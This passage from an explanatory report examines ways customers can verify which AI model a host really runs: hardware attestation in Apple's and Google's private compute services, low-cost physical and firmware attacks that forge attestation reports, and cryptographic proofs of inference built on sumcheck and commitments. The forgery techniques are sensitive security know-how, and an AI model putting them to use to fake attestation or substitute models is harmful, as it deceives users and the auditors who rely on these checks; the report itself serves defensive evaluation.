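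Liang and colleagues' system tests the finished model rather than the training run, even though "PoT" in its name stands for "proof of training". The developer first commits to its secret weights. An auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. Because the commitment comes first, the developer can't prepare a special model for the test. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times are sums of separate measurements on artificial inputs, so a complete system may be slower.

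This would help a customer who doubts a developer's benchmark scores. It can't show what data went into the model, and any other model that predicts the text equally well would pass too, including one with a backdoor.

### How far this is from the largest models

Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, roughly 600 times as many as Open-1B and 100,000 times as many as the network in Kaizen's test. Nobody can currently prove or independently repeat the training of a model that large. Hatta wants reproducibility to become a condition of openness, but concedes that demanding it for trillion-weight models makes little sense at 2026 prices. Hatta suggests starting with small models and letting outsiders rebuild only parts of a training run.

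Getting identical numerical results may be the easiest part of the problem to solve. *CertiSum* (2026) aims to make training with 4-bit numbers produce identical bits on different platforms. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes kernels that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built to make its training repeatable with little loss of speed. DeepSeek wanted them for its own purposes, such as finding hardware and software faults. Repeatable training on DeepSeek's machines doesn't guarantee the same bits on another type of chip. To rebuild the model, outsiders would also need the complete training data, which developers of open-weight models seldom publish.

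## How does trusted hardware report which model is running?

Users of a closed model can't inspect its weights, but they might still learn which files a server has loaded if the server's hardware reports them through a process called *attestation*. A chip maker builds a secret key into each processor, and the processor uses the key to sign a statement about the software it has started. The host owns the processor but isn't supposed to be able to extract the key, though some physical attacks have got around this protection. According to Cai and colleagues, the user then relies on the chip maker's integrity instead of the host's honesty.

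### From the chip to the user

A signed statement would mean little if the host could alter the program afterwards, so the processor runs the program in a trusted execution environment. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, says the processor encrypts the environment's memory and keeps every other program on the machine out of it, including the operating system. The processor also disables the debugging tools that could pause or change the program. The host can still switch the machine off, but it can't read or change the environment's contents.

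A request to such a server goes through these steps:

1. *Measuring.* While starting up, the machine hashes each piece of software before running it and folds the hashes into one running value. If $m_{k-1}$ is the value so far and $f_k$ is the next file, the new value is
$$m_k = H\big(m_{k-1} \,\|\, H(f_k)\big),$$
where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two strings. The final value $m$ is the *measurement*. It depends on every file and on their order, and software that starts later can add to it but can't undo an earlier entry.
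2. *Making a key.* The program inside the environment generates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key and gives out the public key $K$.
3. *Sending a challenge.* The user's software sends a random number $c$ that it has never used before.
4. *Signing.* The chip signs the measurement, the challenge and the public key together: $R = \text{Sign}_{\text{chip}}(m, c, K)$.
5. *Checking.* The user's software holds the chip maker's public key, with which it can confirm that the maker certified this chip's key and that the chip signed the report. It then checks that $c$ is the number it sent and compares $m$ with a published value.
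6. *Encrypting.* If everything matches, the user's software encrypts the request so that only the holder of the private key can read it. The reply comes back over the same protected connection.

The challenge stops the host from reusing a report made before it changed the software. The public key ties the report to one environment, so the host can't show a genuine report from one machine and read the request on another.

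Unlike the statistical tests and random checks described earlier, attestation covers every request that the user sends this way. A host can't divert a tenth of them to a cheaper server, because that server doesn't have the private key. The program on the trusted hardware could still forward requests itself, and someone would have to read its source code to rule that out. The user's own software also has to check the attestation, because if a reseller does it, the user has to trust the reseller to report the result truthfully.

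### Which measurement is the right one?

The user's software needs a trustworthy list of good measurements. Google (2023) described a solution for Oak, its open-source software for trusted execution environments. Google signs a statement endorsing a particular version and enters it in a *transparency log*, a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. The user's software checks the signature and the log entry, and confirms that the version in the report is the endorsed one. If these checks pass, the software is dealing with the same public version as everyone else. As with Sigstore's log of signed models, a special version for one customer would leave a public record.

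A logged measurement doesn't show what the program does, so outsiders need a reproducible build to check the program against its source code. In *They don't care about this*, Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026) examined 115 deployments of trusted execution environments and couldn't reproduce 91% of them. In 80% of cases, the source code, a reference build to compare with, or both were missing. For most of these systems, an outsider could confirm that the program was the approved one but couldn't trace it to its source.

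*Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to link a program to its source code while keeping the source secret. A build program running in a trusted execution environment compiles the source and issues a signed report containing the source's hash and the compiled program's measurement. An auditor who has read that source under a confidentiality agreement can then vouch for the program on a user's server. Only the build program has to be open to public inspection.

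### Getting the weights into the report

The methods described so far identify a program but not the weights, which are in separate files. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program is a general-purpose loader that can run many models, so its hash alone, like vLLM's, doesn't identify the model. Cai and colleagues therefore call for verifiable measurements of both the serving software and the weights, and a way for users to get the correct hashes.

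An operator can make the hardware's signed report identify the model in several ways. It can include the weight files in what the machine measures at startup, which gives each model its own measurement. It can also put the expected hash of the weights in the measured settings and have the loader refuse any other file. Or the loader can hash whatever it loads and add the result to the signed report. In the last two cases, users have to trust the loader to check or report the hash correctly, so its source code needs careful reading.

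This works best for open-weight models, because anyone can compute the correct hash from the file the developer released. Quantized copies have different hashes, so the check would also catch the ones that most of the statistical tests missed. The server hashes the weights only when it loads them, so the check doesn't slow down individual replies.

The measurement has to cover the settings too, because some serving programs can quantize a model after loading the original file. The file's hash would then be correct even though the model was running at the wrong precision. The measurement also has to cover the system prompt, the filters and the rules for routing requests, and the report omits any of these that sit outside the protected environment. Even an accurate report doesn't rule out a badly configured server. The vLLM engineer's first copy of Kimi K2 had a faulty chat template, but it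 would have passed a check against the published files.

### Protecting the graphics processor

A server's main processor (CPU) manages the program, but graphics processors (GPUs) do most of a language model's arithmetic. The requests and weights have to travel from the CPU to the GPUs, and a host that could change them on the way or inside a GPU could change the answer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to extend the protection to the GPUs.

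Some GPUs, such as NVIDIA's H100, can run a protected environment of their own. In this mode, the GPU encrypts its traffic with the CPU, turns off its debugging features and signs its own attestation reports. The CPU decrypts the user's request inside its own protected environment and encrypts it again for the GPU, which decrypts it in its private memory. The user depends on reports from two chips, often from two makers. The GPU's report covers the chip and its built-in software, while the hash of the weights usually has to come from the loader on the CPU.

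If the GPU lacks these features, the hardware can instead let only the CPU's protected environment communicate with it. Data then passes between the two chips unencrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this arrangement isn't completely secure and that the GPU still needs some protections of its own.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 to handle requests that are too demanding for the models on its phones and computers. According to Husain and Nguyen's *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (2026), an Apple device validates the server's attestation and confirms that the server's software appears in a public log before it releases the key that decrypts a request. Apple also publishes the software images and a research environment for running them, so outside researchers can take the programs apart, which they couldn't do with hashes alone.

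Outsiders can't easily connect the programs Apple publishes for Private Cloud Compute (PCC) to source code. Apple has released only some of the source, and *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple doesn't offer reproducible builds. Husain and Nguyen add that Apple may publish some programs up to 90 days late. Outsiders still examine what is available, and Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one of them received $150,000 for finding a flaw in PCC.

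PCC also makes it harder to single out one user. An independent relay hides the user's IP address, and the system picks servers at random. The connection is designed not to identify the user, though Apple's servers could still recognize someone from the text of a request.

In June 2026, Apple began to extend PCC to Google's data centers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel CPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Apple's own servers still run alongside them. Apple still decides which software its devices will accept, and it keeps a tamper-evident ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. For the most sensitive components, the attestation relies on at least two separate vendors, so a failure at one shouldn't be enough to forge a report. Apple said it would phase in the full set of protections over a summer preview, publish all the programs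 and update its security guide later in the year. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, add that Apple and Google developed open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

None of this was designed to tell users which model is answering. According to Dittmar and colleagues, Apple's core promises are that it never stores user data, uses the data only to answer the request, and makes both claims verifiable. They also found that the device chooses between its local model and PCC without telling the user, and that it has no setting to use only local models.

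The researchers ran benchmarks on PCC between December 2025 and early March 2026. To check whether the model had changed during that time, they repeated some requests and compared the answers. The answers stayed the same, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. PCC is one of the most thoroughly documented attested services, but the researchers checked its model with the kind of test that a customer of any ordinary service could use.

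### Google's Private AI Compute

Google launched a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models for features on Pixel phones. Google's main promise is again privacy, and its *Private AI Compute* announcement says that nobody but the user can access the data, "not even Google."

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a system in which the user's phone directly checks only the first server in a chain. The phone and this front-end server attest to each other. The front-end server then connects to further servers, the last of which run the model on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The servers behind the front end get the credentials they need to connect only after their attestation passes Google's checks against internal reference values. The phone relies on the front-end server, which relies on the servers behind it, so even if every server passes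 its checks, the user doesn't see a measurement of the server that runs the model.

Google's CPU servers use AMD's trusted execution environments, while its TPUs run on a "hardened" platform that Google describes as comparable. Google blocks administrators from logging in to these machines and relies partly on the physical security of its data centers.

Google publishes hashes of the service's application programs in a public ledger before the programs handle any traffic. The ledger doesn't include the programs. Google gave outside auditors access to programs and source code, and NCC Group (2025) lists 21 person-days for reviewing the architecture, 20 for attestation and encryption, and 44 for other components, including the system's log. The review covers only the versions the auditors saw. Google said in its November 2025 paper that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation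 evidence in future releases. The paper doesn't mention publishing hashes of the weights.

### Services that run other people's models

A smaller host has more to gain from attestation, because its customers have less reason to trust it. Tinfoil (2025), a company that runs AI services in trusted execution environments, publishes its application code on GitHub. GitHub's servers compile the code, compute the measurements and record them in Sigstore's public log, along with the source version and the tools used. Customers can therefore trace a running program back to public code. As of January 2025, they still had to trust GitHub to compile the code faithfully, but Tinfoil was working on reproducible builds to remove that need.

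A log like this identifies the application. To verify an open-weight model as well, a customer would have to find the hash of the weights in the measured code or settings and compare it with the hash of the developer's file. A service that promises only privacy uses the same chips and signatures as one that also provides evidence of the model's identity, so a customer can't tell from the word "attested" which one is on offer.

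### An approved list can contain more than one program

Husain and Nguyen tested what a log entry does and doesn't guarantee, using simulated servers instead of Apple's system. Their client accepts a server running program $B$, with measurement $m(B)$, if

$$\text{the attestation of } m(B) \text{ is valid} \quad\text{and}\quad m(B) \in \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the log of approved programs. They wrote two programs that processed photographs and put both in the log. On 27 photographs, both programs passed every check and returned identical files. One of them also secretly kept about 48 kilobytes of data per photograph, enough to reconstruct a small version of the picture almost perfectly. When the researchers removed this program from the log, the client rejected it, so the checks themselves worked.

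This isn't evidence that Apple does anything of the kind, and the researchers say so. They were concerned with privacy, but the same reasoning applies to checking which model is running. If an operator's log contains one release that loads the full 16-bit weights and another that loads a 4-bit copy, a client that accepts any logged release will accept both. A user who paid for the 16-bit version needs a client that accepts only that release. The log makes this possible because the two releases have different measurements, but somebody has to work out which measurement belongs to which model.

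### When the weights are secret

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design also uses attestation to let a developer run a closed model on another company's machines without letting that company copy the weights. The developer encrypts the weights before storing them with the host, and a separate key server holds the key. When the loader starts, it sends the key server its attestation report and a new public key. The key server checks that the report comes from the approved loader, then encrypts the weights' key so that only this loader can read it. The weights are readable only inside the protected environment.

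Whoever controls the key server can decrypt the weights. If the developer uses the cloud company's key service, an intruder who takes over the developer's account could change the access rules. The developer could run the key server on its own machine, but would have to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network. Placing the key server inside the trusted execution environment keeps the key from everyone, including the developer's staff, but is the hardest option to build.

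The Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard from the company OPAQUE, sets rules for this kind of exchange. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the key server issues a single-use challenge. The CPU's report, and the GPU's where the developer requires it, ties that challenge to the running program and a key for the reply. The key server then checks that the signatures are valid, the certificates haven't been revoked, and the report is fresh. If anything doesn't match, the weights stay encrypted. The developer can also withdraw access later.

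OPAQUE reports that it ran the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers, but the public demonstration runs the key server's and loader's logic in a single ordinary program, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The standard's 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. They can show that the logic works, but anyone who wants to rely on the standard has to test it on real hardware.

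These systems mainly protect the developer from the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat letting users verify the program as beneficial but optional, and note that users who can't verify it have to trust the developer. Even a user who verifies the loader learns only that an approved loader is running and that someone gave it the key to the weights it loaded.

A developer could publish a hash of its weights without revealing the weights themselves, as in *IMMACULATE*, and the loader could include the hash of the decrypted weights in every report. Users could then check that the two hashes match. If outside evaluators published the hash of the model they had tested, users could also check that the test results still applied. *AViD Workshop 2026* singles out this use as commercially valuable.

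### What it costs

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running Llama 3 8B on one H100, with and without a trusted execution environment:

| Measure | Simultaneous requests | Without protection | With protection | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15.38% fewer |
| Tokens per second, all requests together | 64 | 971 | 943 | 2.88% fewer |
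| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9.23% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16.18% longer |

Commercial hosts serve many customers at once and charge by the token, so the 2.88% figure matters most to them. Few users would notice an extra 11 milliseconds before an answer begins. The slowdown is far smaller than in SGLang's repeatable mode. If these results hold for other models, a host that already has suitable chips can't easily cite running costs as a reason not to offer attestation. It would still have to pay engineers to set up the system, publish the measurements and keep them up to date.

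But the test used a small model that fits on one chip. A model the size of Kimi K2 has to be split across several chips, which constantly exchange intermediate results. The connections between these chips also need protection, which may add more overhead than protecting the connection between one CPU and one GPU. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between chips out of their design and treat the accelerator as a single device.

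The AViD workshop's report concludes that current trusted hardware systems typically aren't suitable for running models with multi-terabyte weights at scale. Apple and Google do run demanding models in their protected services, so size doesn't rule out attestation altogether. But both companies had to combine it with a great deal of custom engineering, and Google's AI chips rely on a hardened platform that Google designed itself. A host that rents standard servers can't easily copy that. For now, such a host will find attestation easiest to offer for smaller open-weight models, which are also the easiest for customers to check in other ways.

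## Can a hardware report be trusted when the provider owns the machine?

Attestation is supposed to let users check a host without trusting it, but the host keeps the machine in its own building, where its staff can open the case. A signed report is reliable only if the chip can protect its key and measurements from them. In autumn 2025, two groups of researchers published three physical attacks that cost about $1,000 or less. Companies that relied on trusted execution environments had often argued that such attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, and earlier researchers had put the cost of one setup at about $170,000.

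### What the attacks achieved

Intel's SGX is a trusted execution environment for servers that protects a single program. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Each attack below requires someone to attach a small device inside the server. The newer ones also require control of the server's system software, which a host already has. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory.

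| Attack | Published | Servers affected | Cost of equipment | Makes false attestations possible for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | September 2025 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation | About $1,000 | Intel SGX |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Intel Xeon, 3rd generation, and AMD servers with DDR4 | Under 50 euros | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Intel Xeon, 4th and 5th generation, Xeon 6, and AMD Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX, Nvidia |
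| DDRop | September 2026 | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | $159 | Intel TDX |

Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed the Battering RAM attack. KU Leuven warned that someone with access to the server could carry it out without leaving a trace.

*TEE.fail* matters most for AI services. In it, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted an attestation key from an Intel server that had Intel's highest trust status. With that key they could sign a report containing any measurement, on any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran an unprotected chat interface for language models that still passed the checks. A host could likewise run a small model and present a report containing the hash of a large one. On AMD's chips, the researchers extracted keys from a program inside the protected environment, which threatens privacy but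 doesn't by itself produce a false report.

Faking a report about a model is easier than reading someone else's prompts, because a host can fake the report on a machine it already owns, while an attacker who wants the prompts has to reach the machine that processes them. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, found that an optional, stronger mode of Intel's TDX would stop an attacker from tampering with another customer's virtual machine, but not from giving the attacker's own machine a false measurement. A visitor can install the researchers' device in minutes, and the attacker does everything else in software.

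### What the chip makers exclude

Intel and AMD both answered that these products don't promise to resist physical attacks. Intel repeated the position it had taken on the two earlier attacks in a security announcement, *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced that it planned no fixes for Battering RAM (*SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, 2025) or TEE.fail (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". AMD does state this limit in a technical paper, but a host that advertises attestation as protection against the host itself promises more than the chip makers do.

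Existing chips will probably stay vulnerable. Chuang and colleagues report that, according to Intel, no update can change the memory encryption in current processors. Intel gave up some of SGX's stronger safeguards to let the server version protect up to a terabyte of memory, compared with up to 512 megabytes on personal computers. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes waiting for new hardware to solve the problem as unrealistic. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports a step toward such hardware, but it apparently concerns AMD's Versal line of reprogrammable chips, not its server processors.

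How much the exclusion matters depends on who might be cheating:

- *A reseller* that only passes requests along can't touch the machine, so attestation still works against it if the user's own software checks the report. It could, however, buy one server and set up as a host.
- *A host with its own servers* is exactly the attacker that the chip makers exclude.
- *A host or developer that rents its servers* can't open them. It would need help from someone at the company that owns them.
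- *An insider's* chances depend on the job. A technician or contractor with a few minutes at the rack could install a device, but a programmer in another city couldn't.
- *An outside intruder* who works over the internet is still within the chip makers' promise, though flaws in the chips can let such an intruder through too.

### Keeping the cheater away from the machine

If the chips can't resist physical attacks, users have to rely on something else to keep untrustworthy people away from the chips. Large clouds already guard their sites. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by someone at the blockchain company Ritual, describes armed guards, biometric locks and constant surveillance at Google's data centers. These measures keep out strangers and any small host that rents servers there, but they don't keep a small host away from servers in its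 own office. In a large cloud, the guards work for the company a user may be worried about, so the user still has to trust the operator.

That trust may be reasonable. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on this technology at Google, arguing that stealing from customers would make no business sense for a cloud company, because a single whistleblower could destroy the business.

Users also need evidence that a machine is in one of these buildings, which an ordinary attestation report doesn't provide. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could silently redirect an attested connection from a legitimate server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the redirection.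 The problem affected a system Meta built for WhatsApp.

Sakurai's solution uses the unique ID of each protected processor. The organization that runs the machines signs a certificate for each ID. Besides making the usual checks, the user's software confirms that the ID in the report has such a certificate. A key stolen from a server in someone's garage won't pass, because the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the garage server's ID, which the organization hasn't certified. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

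Intel has a similar scheme for its own chips, and AMD has one intended for cloud companies. *Mind the Gap* describes another that combines evidence from the chip maker and the data center's operator. An alliance called Proof of Cloud sends people to check who controls a machine.

Location evidence helps most when a small host rents from a cloud that the user trusts. A small host can also sign for servers in its own office, but that only proves that it controls them, and its control is the reason to doubt its reports. If the user doesn't trust the cloud, the cloud's signature doesn't help. Sakurai's design doesn't cover attackers who can physically reach the organization's own machines.

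*AViD Workshop 2026* reports a need for server enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. These enclosures could expose a technician who opens a server at night. They could also expose tampering by the provider itself, whether a small host or a large cloud company, but only if someone independent inspects the enclosure or receives its alarms.

Requiring chips from several makers can force a cheater to defeat more than one product. Apple does this for the most sensitive parts of its service in Google's data centers. A second maker's chip helps only if it can't be fooled through the first and both reports demonstrably come from the same machine. TEE.fail broke a system that used chips from two makers. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that Nvidia's attestation relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor,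 so breaking the processor's protection was enough. Meeting both conditions would make cheating much harder for a small host. A large cloud may have an advantage, since some clouds make their own security chips. If Google's Titan chip counts as one of the two vendors in Apple's arrangement, Google would have to defeat only the other vendor's chip.

Some blockchain networks used to let anyone with a valid hardware report contribute a machine. According to the Ritual essay, the WireTap researchers joined the test network of one of them, Secret Network, with a forged report and received a secret that its machines share. They recommended that such networks stop admitting unknown operators based on a report alone. Every network that published a response to the attacks either already had other entry rules or added some. These rules keep out a small host unless someone vouches for it. Large clouds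 usually vouch for hosts, so the rules don't restrain the clouds themselves, and trust becomes concentrated in a few companies.

These measures do little against a state that can give orders to the cloud company. The guards would let its agents in, and the location certificate would still be accurate. The Ritual essay also speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root keys of every processor they sell, which a government could demand. It notes that the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which are demands for records that the recipient can't disclose to the customer. They don't order changes to a model's answers, so the figure is better evidence of a threat to privacy than of model substitution.

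*AViD Workshop 2026* also concludes that hardware reports are probably insufficient on their own when a state controls the data center. It suggests adding outside measurements, such as power consumption, which are harder to manipulate. These measurements are coarse, though, and probably couldn't distinguish a model from a retrained copy of itself.

A user could instead send each request to operators in several countries and compare the answers, if they all run the model in a repeatable way. Suppose each of three operators has an independent 10% chance of being controlled by a hostile state. The chance that all three are controlled is $0.1^3$, or 0.1%, and in every other case an honest operator's answer would expose an altered one. But each added operator also raises the chance that a hostile state can read the user's text, from 10% with one operator to $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%, with three.

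### Trust in the chip maker

Even if the building is perfectly guarded, users depend on the chip maker's keys. Anyone who controls the maker's root key could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Users also depend on *firmware*, the software built into the hardware, and several attacks on AMD's chips in 2026 required no physical access. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged attestation reports with software alone, and Tom's Hardware reports that the attack succeeded every time. *Mior* (2026) describes another software attack that can forge valid reports. In November, *SKYFALL* showed that privileged software could read data from protected virtual machines.

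These attacks require control of the server's system software. A cloud company has that control, and so does a host with a whole machine to itself, but a customer who rents one virtual machine normally doesn't. Chip makers can fix many such flaws with an update, and a report includes the firmware version, so users can refuse machines that haven't installed it. An update doesn't help if the root secret behind the chip's attestation keys has leaked. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software to extract that secret from an older AMD server processor, the EPYC Milan. Someone who has the secret can sign a report that describes a fully updated machine, whatever is actually running.

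Cloud companies add their own firmware. When the Ritual essay appeared, Google published its firmware for protected virtual machines only as a binary, without the source code. Microsoft had released the source code for the corresponding layer in Azure, but outsiders couldn't confirm that the running version was built from it.

The supply chain is another risk. De Meulemeester and colleagues warn that someone could plant a device like theirs while a server is in transit, so an honest host might run a compromised machine without knowing it. Open chip designs that outsiders can inspect would reduce the need to trust chip makers, but according to the essay, they are years away. Cryptographic proofs of inference don't depend on a trusted chip, but they take far more computation.

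### Who can rely on it

Attestation works best when the party most likely to cheat doesn't control the building where the servers are kept. A typical case is a small company that runs an open-weight model on servers rented from a large cloud provider. The company could save money by substituting a cheaper model, but it can't open the servers, and the cloud provider has little reason to help it cheat. A developer can also use attestation to protect its service from remote intruders and most of its own employees.

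Attestation gives customers a weaker guarantee when the host owns its servers. The equipment for an attack costs a small fraction of the price of a server, so the expense won't deter a host that wants to cheat. Attestation would still catch a host that loaded the wrong file by accident. To cheat, a host would have to tamper with its hardware or exploit a security flaw, and it couldn't easily pass either off as a configuration mistake.

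Attestation is least useful to people who distrust the cloud company or the government it answers to. A journalist who suspects that officials have ordered a cloud company to alter a model's answers can't rule that out with a report from a machine in that company's building.

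## How does a cryptographic proof of inference work, and what does it cost?

Cryptographic proofs of inference could help the journalist who distrusts the data center, because they don't depend on who owns the machine or what someone has attached to it. The host, or *prover*, sends a proof file along with its answer, and the customer, or *verifier*, checks it with a small program. If the check passes, the answer follows from the input and from weights that the host committed to earlier. The verifier doesn't need the weights or a graphics processor, but making the proof takes far more computation than producing the answer.

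### Checking a product without multiplying

A language model spends most of its computation on multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s, the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product with much less work than computing it. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$ for

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

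The last entry is wrong, since $3\times 6 + 4\times 8 = 50$. To check the claim, the verifier picks a random column of numbers, say $r = (2, 5)$, and multiplies both sides by it. On the left, the verifier multiplies $B$ by $r$ first and then $A$ by the result, and so never has to work out $AB$:

$$Br=\begin{pmatrix}40\\54\end{pmatrix},\qquad A(Br)=\begin{pmatrix}148\\336\end{pmatrix},\qquad Cr=\begin{pmatrix}148\\341\end{pmatrix}.$$

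Because 336 isn't 341, the claim is false. The verifier would have missed this error only if the second random number had been 0. If each random number has $q$ possible values, any wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/q$.

Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices in the ordinary way takes $n^3$ multiplications, while the check takes $3n^2$. For $n = 4{,}096$, that is about 69 billion versus 50 million. But the prover has to fix $C$ before it learns $r$. If it knew $r$ was $(2, 5)$, it could add 5 to the first entry of a row and subtract 2 from the second, and the changes would cancel out.

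Freivalds' test isn't enough for a hosted model, because the customer would have to read all three matrices. One of them contains the model's weights, which may be secret and are usually too large for the customer's machine.

### Whole numbers instead of decimals

The rounding that makes ordinary inference hard to repeat would also break the equations in a proof, so the prover needs exact arithmetic. It converts the model to whole numbers, for example by storing 0.37 as 37 and recording the factor of 100.

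The proof treats these whole numbers as elements of a *finite field*. In the simplest kind, the elements are the numbers from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime, and every result is replaced by its remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 7$, for instance, $5 + 4 = 2$ and $3 \times 5 = 1$. Addition, multiplication and division (except by zero) give exact results. The field must be large enough that the model's own numbers don't wrap around.

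Two different polynomials of degree at most $d$ over a field of $p$ elements can agree at no more than $d$ points. If a prover sends the wrong polynomial, a check at one random point will therefore expose it with probability at least $1 - d/p$.

### Checking a long sum

Every entry of a matrix product is a sum of products. The *sumcheck protocol*, which dates from about 1990, lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up.

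Take the entry that was wrong above, which comes from the row $(3, 4)$ and the column $(6, 8)$. The prover turns each pair into a straight line that passes through its two numbers at $x = 0$ and $x = 1$. The row becomes $a(x) = 3 + x$ and the column becomes $b(x) = 6 + 2x$. Their product is

$$g(x) = a(x)\,b(x) = 18 + 12x + 2x^2,$$

and $g(0) + g(1) = 18 + 32 = 50$, which is the correct entry. An honest prover sends $g$. A prover who claims 51 has to send some other polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 51, such as $h(x) = 18 + 13x + 2x^2$. The verifier then picks a random point, say 5, and compares $h(5) = 133$ with $a(5)\,b(5) = 8 \times 16 = 128$. The mismatch exposes the false claim.

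Longer sums take more rounds. In each round, the prover sends one short polynomial, the verifier replies with a random number, and the number of terms halves. A sum of 4,096 products takes 12 rounds, and the verifier accepts a false sum with probability at most $24/p$. The verifier can also combine all the entries of a matrix product using random multipliers, much as in Freivalds' test, so that one sum checks the whole matrix product.

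At the end, the verifier needs a single value of $a$ and a single value of $b$. If $a$ holds the activations from the layer below, its value becomes the next claim to check. The verifier works backwards from the answer to the input, which it already has. This method is called GKR, after its three inventors. Shahabi explains in *GKR for LLM Inference Proving* that it avoids much of the usual overhead because the prover commits only to the inputs and outputs, and sumcheck checks the steps between them.

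### Committing to the weights

The value of $b$ depends on the weights, which the verifier doesn't have, so a dishonest prover could make up whatever value it needs. A commitment to the weights prevents this. It has to be *binding*, so that the prover can't change the weights later, and *hiding*, so that nobody can work the weights out from it.

The prover has to reveal the value of $b$ at a random point and show that it is right without revealing the weights. A *polynomial commitment* makes this possible. A Merkle tree can also commit to the weights, but the prover can only reveal them one at a time that way, and the value of $b$ depends on many of them.

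One way to build a cryptographic proof of inference starts with an error-correcting code, which is also what lets a scratched disc still play. The prover encodes the weights as a longer list, in which changing even one weight changes a large share of the entries. It then hashes this list into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If two encoded lists differ in half their entries, opening 128 random entries will miss the difference with a probability of only $1/2^{128}$. The spot checks that Anchuri and colleagues proposed take less computation but would usually miss a single altered activation. Real protocols are more complicated, but the encoding lets them catch a tiny change by looking at very little data.

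### Rounding, softmax and other functions

A model also uses operations other than sums and products. It rounds numbers, and it uses *softmax*, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, both in choosing the next token and in setting how much attention each earlier token gets. For these operations, the prover can use a table that lists every allowed input with its correct output, and show that every input-output pair in its calculation appears in the table.

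In one common method, the prover merges each pair into a single number. Let $a_i$ be the merged pairs that the calculation used, $t_j$ the entries of the table, and $m_j$ the number of times that the calculation used entry $j$. The verifier picks a random $\alpha$ and checks that

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\alpha - a_i} = \sum_j \frac{m_j}{\alpha - t_j}.$$

If the calculation used the first entry twice and the third once, both sides equal $2/(\alpha - t_1) + 1/(\alpha - t_3)$. A pair that isn't in the table adds a fraction to the left side that no term on the right matches, so the two sides differ for almost every $\alpha$.

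A table for a 16-bit input needs 65,536 rows, and one for a 32-bit input needs more than 4 billion. Since $e^{u+v} = e^u e^v$, a prover can split a 16-bit exponent into two 8-bit halves and use two tables of 256 rows instead. It can prove a division with a multiplication and a lookup. To show that 17 divided by 5 rounds down to 3, for example, it shows that $17 = 5 \times 3 + 2$ and uses a small table to show that the remainder, 2, is less than 5.

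### Proofs without a conversation

In the steps above, the verifier keeps sending random numbers, so it would have to stay online while the prover works. Modern systems avoid this by hashing everything the prover has sent so far and using the result as the next random number. The prover can't choose a convenient number, because changing any earlier message changes the hash. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later.

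A cheater could still retry in private until the hash produced a favorable value, so each attempt must have an extremely small chance of success. FlashProve, the prototype that Anthropic released in November 2026, aims for 128-bit security, meaning a cheater should need around $2^{128}$ steps. According to *Anthropic 开源 FlashProve 系统* (杨, 2026), it runs about 2,000 sumchecks per inference and relies on the BLAKE2 hash function. Some other proof systems use elliptic curves, which a large quantum computer could break.

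A good proof system has three properties:

- *Completeness:* if the prover follows the rules and its claim is true, the verifier accepts.
- *Soundness:* if the claim is false, the verifier accepts with only negligible probability, whatever the prover does within the limits of feasible computation.
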